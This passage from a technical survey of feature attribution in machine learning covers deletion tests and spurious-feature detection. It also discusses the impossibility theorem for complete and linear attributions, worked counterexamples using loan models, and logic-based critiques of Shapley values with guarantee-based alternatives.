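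The main objection to deletion tests is that deleting parts of a photograph gives the network an unfamiliar image. Here, the 50,000 training images already include incomplete birds, and if several species could match what is left of a bird, all of them count as correct. This avoids the objection without having to train a new network for every attribution method, which ROAR requires.

Removing one part at a time still underestimates the importance of features that can replace each other. Suppose a species can be identified by its beak alone or its tail alone. If a network uses both, its output may change little when only one is removed, just as the loan applicant keeps her score if she loses only her income. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this check treats the parts as if they worked separately.

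Another of their checks gives an explanation full marks if it includes all the parts in any one set that is enough to identify the species. But in the example above, an explanation that included only the tail would get full marks even if the network used only the beak. The removal test would reveal that error, because removing the tail would have no effect. Hesse and colleagues applied their checks to 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods and averaged three kinds of score. The separate scores are more useful than the average for finding a spurious feature, because a good average can hide a failure on the check that matters.

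### Features nobody suspects

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a timestamp can test this without attributions by adding the timestamp to some images, removing it from others and comparing the outputs. Attributions are most valuable for finding features she has not thought of, but the evidence for them is weakest for this use.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models that verifiably relied on planted artefacts and tested three kinds of explanation, including feature attribution. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know which artefact to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions could also suggest that a model depended on an artefact when it did not. For example, a network's lower layers might respond to a bright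 tag while its upper layers do not use that response. A propagation rule that fails to account for the upper layers could then highlight the tag.

False alarms limit what a developer can conclude from a suspicious heatmap. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a theorem about how far attributions can identify spurious features. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic reply to Adebayo and colleagues, stating in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It also compares explanations of models trained with and without a spurious feature. Such a comparison can show that the explanations contain a trace of the feature, but a developer usually has no model trained without the feature for comparison.

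People may also fail to act on what attributions show. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* reports a user study in which participants saw heatmaps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and judged whether a dog-breed classifier was ready to sell. They rated the normal model appropriately and firmly rejected models with other faults. Their ratings of the model that relied on backgrounds varied widely, and they did not clearly reject it. The paper concludes that people may not make reliable decisions even when a method can diagnose a spurious feature.

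The students in the wolf experiment did much better, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to LIME. The students knew some machine learning, saw errors that suggested the classifier relied on snow, and were asked how it worked. A person who is asked only whether a product is ready may notice the background and still not realise that relying on it will cause errors elsewhere.

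### When the heatmap is right and the reader is wrong

An attribution can fail because its scores are wrong or because someone draws the wrong conclusion from correct scores. Zhou and colleagues measured only the first kind of failure, since their experiments involved no people. In the dog-breed study, the heatmaps may have been poor, and the participants may also have misread them.

A correct heatmap can mislead. Suppose a network identifies a bird species only by a slight colour shift that an artist has applied to the bird. An accurate heatmap would highlight the bird, and most people would conclude that the network had learned what the species looks like. The heatmap shows where the network's evidence is, but not that the evidence is the colour. The horse tag was easier to diagnose because the text was the only thing in that corner of the photograph.

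*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this problem with a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. Relevance propagation highlights its head, which has a black eye and a red stripe, but a reader can't tell whether the network used the colour or the shape of these markings. The network's heatmaps of other birds also nearly always highlight the head or upper body, so they reveal little about how it tells species apart.

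Concept relevance propagation sends relevance back only through selected units in a hidden layer, which gives a separate heatmap for each unit. It also shows other images in which the same unit was highly relevant, to help a person work out what the unit responds to. For the flicker, the most relevant units responded to dots, and their heatmaps covered the bird's body, whereas the ordinary heatmap had drawn attention to the head.

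The reader still has to name what the example images have in common. Achtibat and colleagues call their own labels, such as "red spot" and "black eyes", subjective. If the examples for a unit are all red and round, the reader may decide that the unit detects colour when it detects shape. Training might reduce such errors. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners who had used a different kind of explanation tool. Most successfully used it to answer questions but struggled with background ideas such as the prior probability of a class, and the paper recommends well-designed tutorials even for experienced users.

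A reader can also test her interpretation on the network. When Achtibat and colleagues found a unit that seemed to respond to a spurious feature, they switched off the most relevant units to see whether the network still predicted the correct class.

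## What an attribution can say about changed inputs

People often use an attribution to predict what would happen if an input changed. An applicant whose income has a positive score may conclude that a higher income would help her, and an auditor who sees a score of zero may conclude that the model does not respond to that feature. In a 2021 study of clinical trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, which measures how well the treatment worked. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* discusses their study and proves that, for a large class of methods, such conclusions do not follow from the attribution.

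### Guessing from the scores

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Suppose the applicant wants to know whether the model's output rises or falls with income near her present income. She sees the attribution and nothing else, then answers "rises" or "falls", perhaps partly by chance. Two numbers measure her decision rule:

- **Specificity** is her lowest probability of answering "rises" over all the models that rise there.
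- **Sensitivity** is her lowest probability of answering "falls" over all the models that fall there.

A perfect rule would score 1 on both. Tossing a coin gives 1/2 and 1/2, and always answering "rises" gives 1 and 0, so guessing without looking at the attribution always gives a total of 1. The main theorem is that no rule can do better if the attribution method is complete and linear:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

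The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours, such as responding to a feature and not responding to it.

Completeness has its usual meaning here: the scores add up to the output minus the average output at the baseline. Linearity concerns models that are sums of one-feature functions, f(x) = f1(x1) + ... + fd(xd). Each feature must get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Together, the two properties determine the scores of such a model:

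Ri = fi(xi) − (average of fi at the baseline)

The score depends on the function's value at the input and its average at the baseline, but not on whether the function is rising or falling at the input.

The theorem also assumes that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of values the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions with either of the behaviours in question inside that range and straight lines outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second assumption. An attribution can correctly show the direction for linear models, which do not meet it.

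A model with one feature z, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 is enough to show how the proof works. Any complete method gives z a score of f(1) − f(0).

| Function | f(0) | f(1) | Attribution | Slope at z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 4z up to z = 0.5, then 3 − 2z | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 − z up to z = 0.5, then z | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 − 5z up to z = 0.5, then z | 3 | 1 | −2 | +1 |

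The second function rises to 2 at z = 0.5 and then falls, so a small increase in z at the input lowers its output. Its attribution is still the same as the first function's. If the user answers "falls" with probability p when she sees a score of 1, she is right about the first function with probability 1 − p and about the second with probability p. These probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of her worst-case probabilities over all models cannot exceed 1.

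The last two functions are identical to the first near the input, but their scores are 0 and −2. Changing a model only far from the input can give the feature any score. The argument extends to models with many features, because linearity lets us choose each feature's function separately.

Some different models must obviously share an attribution, since a few numbers cannot describe a whole function. The theorem is stronger because it guarantees two such models for any difference the user wants to detect. The failure also occurs at the input she is asking about, whereas in Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem it can be far away. Finally, the theorem concerns a single fixed model, while Caraker and colleagues' result on collinear features compares retrained models.

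### Which methods the theorem covers

Interventional Shapley values are complete and linear, and so are integrated gradients if the model is smooth enough. The theorem also covers quantitative input influence when it uses Shapley values to explain one applicant's score, because the calculation is then the same as for interventional Shapley values. A positive influence for income therefore does not imply that a rise in income would raise the applicant's score.

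Conditional Shapley values are complete, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that they are guaranteed to give an unused feature zero only if the features are independent. They are not linear when features are dependent, so the proof does not apply. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result to hold but have not proved it. The one-feature examples still apply, because the two kinds of Shapley value are the same when there are no other features.

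The gradient, which is not complete, gives the correct answer about very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues state that a test based on it can achieve a specificity and sensitivity of 1 for small enough changes. However, in their proof they choose the size of the change after fixing the model. A function can be flat for a short distance and then rise steeply, so a user who knows only the gradient doesn't know how far it holds.

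LIME is neither complete nor linear, so it needs a separate argument. With default settings for tables and a wide kernel, its coefficients compare average outputs inside and outside a feature's original bin. Suppose the applicant's income is in a bin from £20,000 to £30,000. One model's score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 across the bin, and another's falls from 0.6 to 0.4. If incomes are evenly spread within the bin and the models agree outside it, LIME gives both models the same coefficient for income, so the applicant cannot tell from it whether a small raise would help.

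For relevance propagation, the answer depends on the rule. The basic rule equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, so dividing a score by the feature's value recovers the slope, unless the value is zero. The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 has no such connection. Compare the lender's network with another that differs only in its last weights:

f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

f = 2 · ReLU(x1 + x2) − 3 · ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

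Both networks output 1 for the applicant whose three features are all 1, and in both networks the rule attributes 1/2 to income and 1/2 to the guarantor. But setting her income to 0 leaves the first network's output at 1 and raises the second's to 2.

### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorem describes the worst case. It requires a rule to work for every model in the class, including networks whose output changes direction just below the applicant's income, which training might never produce. This standard is normal in statistics, where a significance test must limit false positives for every possibility that the null hypothesis allows. But if real models are more regular, attributions could still be a good guide in practice.

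Bilodeau and colleagues respond first with an average over simple models. They consider f = axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If n is 2 and the baseline averages 0 for x and 0.6 for x², the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30 per cent of the time. In general, they prove that the signs differ in at least a quarter of cases if the baseline averages zero. The failure therefore doesn't require extreme models, although training a network is different from drawing a from a normal distribution.

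Their second response is an experiment on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, covering wine, credit approval, chess, proteins in *E. coli* and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks that differed only in their random seeds, and explained 20 test cases with each. To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time through 20 values within 10 per cent of its range on either side and recorded the output. They then asked whether the attributions could predict two things:

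- **Recourse:** whether raising the feature gives a higher average output than lowering it.
- **Spurious features:** whether the output varies more with this feature than it does in 80 per cent of comparable cases.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds small random noise sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than chance on the images. Ranges from 1 to 50 per cent gave similar results. Integrated gradients generally did worse when the baseline was zero (the average of the rescaled data) than when it had every feature at its minimum.

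The results on tabular data are stronger evidence against SHAP than the results on images. On images, the software estimated SHAP values by hiding groups of pixels, but the questions were about single pixels, so the estimate may account for some of the failure. The networks were also small by current standards.

The experiment partly supports the objection too. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that slopes worked on some tables because the networks had learned fairly simple functions there. An attribution can therefore be informative when the model is regular, but only to a user who already knows that it is. If a lender can guarantee that its score never falls as income rises, the applicant doesn't need an attribution to learn the direction of the effect.

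### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can find out how it responds to a changed input by changing the input. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple version for detecting whether the output responds to a feature. The user tries n random values of the feature within a distance δ and reports a dependence if any of them changes the output enough. If the output can never change faster than L per unit of the feature, and the smallest change that matters is ε, then the test has a specificity of 1 and

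sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a sensitivity of 92 per cent. The test gives no false positives, because it reports only changes it has observed. The user needs to know L, because otherwise a narrow spike could lie between the values she tries. Knowing L would not make the attributions reliable, because the impossibility theorem also holds for models with limited steepness.

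Direct queries can also need fewer altered inputs. In the experiments on tabular data, each SHAP explanation used 500 sampled feature sets and 100 baseline cases, or about 50,000 altered inputs. Direct queries found the right answer with 20 altered inputs per feature.

The number of queries needed rises steeply when features change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that testing ten pixels of a watermark with a sensitivity above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 queries. An attribution may help a user choose which queries to run, provided she does not treat it as the result of the test.

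### What one number per feature loses

The theorem does not cover changes that reach the baseline. With one feature, a complete attribution describes such a change exactly, so a score of 1 means that setting the feature to its baseline lowers the output by 1. With two features, a complete attribution may not describe the change correctly. Suppose one lender requires either a sufficient income or a guarantor, and another requires both.

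| Income, guarantor | Either suffices: min(1, x1 + x2) | Both are needed: x1 · x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of each feature at (1, 1), zero baseline** | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Fall in output if one feature is removed** | 0 | 1 |

An applicant with both features gets the same explanation from the two lenders. If her guarantor withdraws, she keeps her full score with the first lender and loses all of it with the second.

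The scores are the same because the Shapley value averages over orders. With the first lender, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. With the second lender, the first adds nothing and the other adds 1. Each feature comes first in half the orders, so both averages are 1/2. More generally, let the output be 0 with neither feature, a with income alone, b with the guarantor alone, and t with both. The Shapley values are

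φ1 = (t + a − b)/2 and φ2 = (t + b − a)/2

Raising a and b by the same amount changes neither score. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, each with its own output, so ten scores cannot preserve all that information.

Replacing features with random coin flips happens to separate these two lenders, giving each feature a score of 1/8 for the first and 3/8 for the second. But other pairs of models still get the same scores. A model that outputs −1 with neither feature, 1/2 with one and 1 with both also gives each feature 3/8, although removing one feature lowers its output by only 1/2.

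Philosophers call the first lender's situation overdetermination. Suppose two people throw stones at a window at the same moment, and either stone alone would have broken it. Theories that define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened imply that neither stone was a cause. Leave-one-out scores have the same flaw. A common repair is to call something a cause if the effect would depend on it after some other change, such as removing the other stone. Some theories also assign a degree of responsibility, 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed. Income then gets 1/2 for the first lender and 1 for the second. This measure distinguishes the two lenders, but it violates completeness, since the second lender's scores add up to 2.

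An analyst who wants to keep Shapley values can report more than one number per feature. One option is to publish the influence of sets as well as of single features. Removing both features lowers the output by 1 with either lender, but removing one lowers it by 0 or 1. Another is an interaction score for each pair:

(output with both) − (output with the first alone) − (output with the second alone) + (output with neither)

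This is −1 for the first lender, where the features can replace each other, and +1 for the second, where both are needed. The whole table can be reconstructed from this number, the two Shapley values and the output with neither feature. But 20 features already form 190 pairs, and features can also interact in groups of three or more.

The third option is to answer a specific counterfactual question, such as what happens if the guarantor withdraws. This takes one run of the model and doesn't require dividing credit among the inputs, but it tests only that change.

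### Irrelevant features with large scores

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use logic to criticize Shapley values. They call a set of features an abductive explanation if fixing those features guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take, and removing any feature from the set would lose that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise. They argue that a feature's score should be zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

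One of their examples can be read as a lender that checks the income of applicants with a job and the savings of those without:

f = (x1 and x2) or (not x1 and x3)

Here x1 means having a job, x2 having enough income and x3 having enough savings. The model refuses an applicant who has a job and enough savings but not enough income. Her job and insufficient income together guarantee the refusal, so her savings are irrelevant. But if all eight combinations of features are equally likely, the Shapley values are −1/4 for her job, −3/8 for her income and 1/8 for her savings.

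A defender can reply that the 1/8 reflects a real dependence. If the applicant changed the job field to "no", she would be approved with her savings and still refused without them. The model uses the savings field, but changing it affects her result only if another field changes too. On this view, relevance and Shapley values measure different things.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers this defence and rejects it. It argues that a score should not be zero for a feature of the greatest importance to a prediction, or largest for one that plays no part in explaining or changing it. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. A small example in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) is harder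 to defend than the lender with savings:

| x1, x2 | Output |
|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | −1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 3/2 |

For the input (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees the output of 1, but its Shapley value is 0, while that of x2 is 1/4. Fixing x1 first raises the average output from 3/4 to 1, and fixing it after x2 lowers the average from 5/4 to 1, so the two effects cancel. The output still depends causally on x1, because changing x1 to 0 raises the output to 3/2. Changing x2 alone has no effect.

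The cause is the one Bilodeau and colleagues identify. *The Explanation Game* (2025) explains that parts of the input space with no bearing on the prediction can change the averages. If the model output 0 whenever x1 is 0, x1 would get 1/2 and x2 would get 0, even though the outputs for inputs with x1 = 1 would be unchanged. The problem does not require jumps in the output, since Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous model with limited steepness in which the feature that fixes the output still gets zero.

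These examples show that an input with a Shapley value of zero can still have influence, contrary to a common reading. This is consistent with Shapley's theorem, whose dummy property guarantees a zero for any input without influence but doesn't rule out a zero for an input whose effects cancel. Létoffé and colleagues go further and define a score as misleading whenever it fails to match relevance. On that definition, any measure of what happens when several inputs change together is likely to count as misleading, even if it measures the role of savings correctly. They call for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions in publications that rely on SHAP. That is reasonable for conclusions like Liu and colleagues' reading of near-zero scores, but less so where an analyst only wanted to divide an output into shares.

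### A score based on guarantees

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but applying it to a different value function, which gives a set of features 1 if fixing those features guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets a Shapley value of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) also offers other measures of responsibility to overcome the SHAP score's drawbacks. The ordinary Shapley values in the table are calculated on the assumption that all combinations of inputs are equally likely.

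| Model and input | Ordinary Shapley values | Guarantee-based scores | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices, (1, 1) | 1/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1/2 | Income; guarantor |
| Both are needed, (1, 1) | 3/8, 3/8 | 1/2, 1/2 | Income with guarantor |
| Job, income and savings, (1, 0, 1) | −1/4, −3/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Job with income |
| Example with outputs from −1/2 to 3/2, (1, 1) | 0, 1/4 | 1, 0 | x1 |

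The new scores correct the last two rows as the critics want, but they cannot distinguish a lender that accepts either feature from one that requires both. The list of abductive explanations can, because it gives two separate reasons for the first lender and one joint reason for the second. The scores also always add up to 1, so they do not show the size of the output. For a numerical output, the user must choose how large a change counts as a different prediction.

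Checking a guarantee is also hard for complex models. nuSHAP, the software that implements the new scores, can instead check the guarantee on a sample of inputs, but it then holds only for that sample. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, using an overlap measure that is 1 when the top five features match. The average overlap ranged from 0 on the digits to 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the rankings, which seems too strong for the iris data. The disagreement cannot show which ranking is better, since the two methods define importance differently.

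An explanation that strictly guarantees a prediction can be too long to be useful. Koriche and colleagues give the example of a loan approval that is guaranteed only by six conditions together, including citizenship, the age of the applicant's account and two years of employment. People can usually keep track of only four or five interacting factors, so they prefer shorter explanations that hold with high probability. The choice of distribution then matters again, because how often an explanation fails depends on which other applicants are considered.
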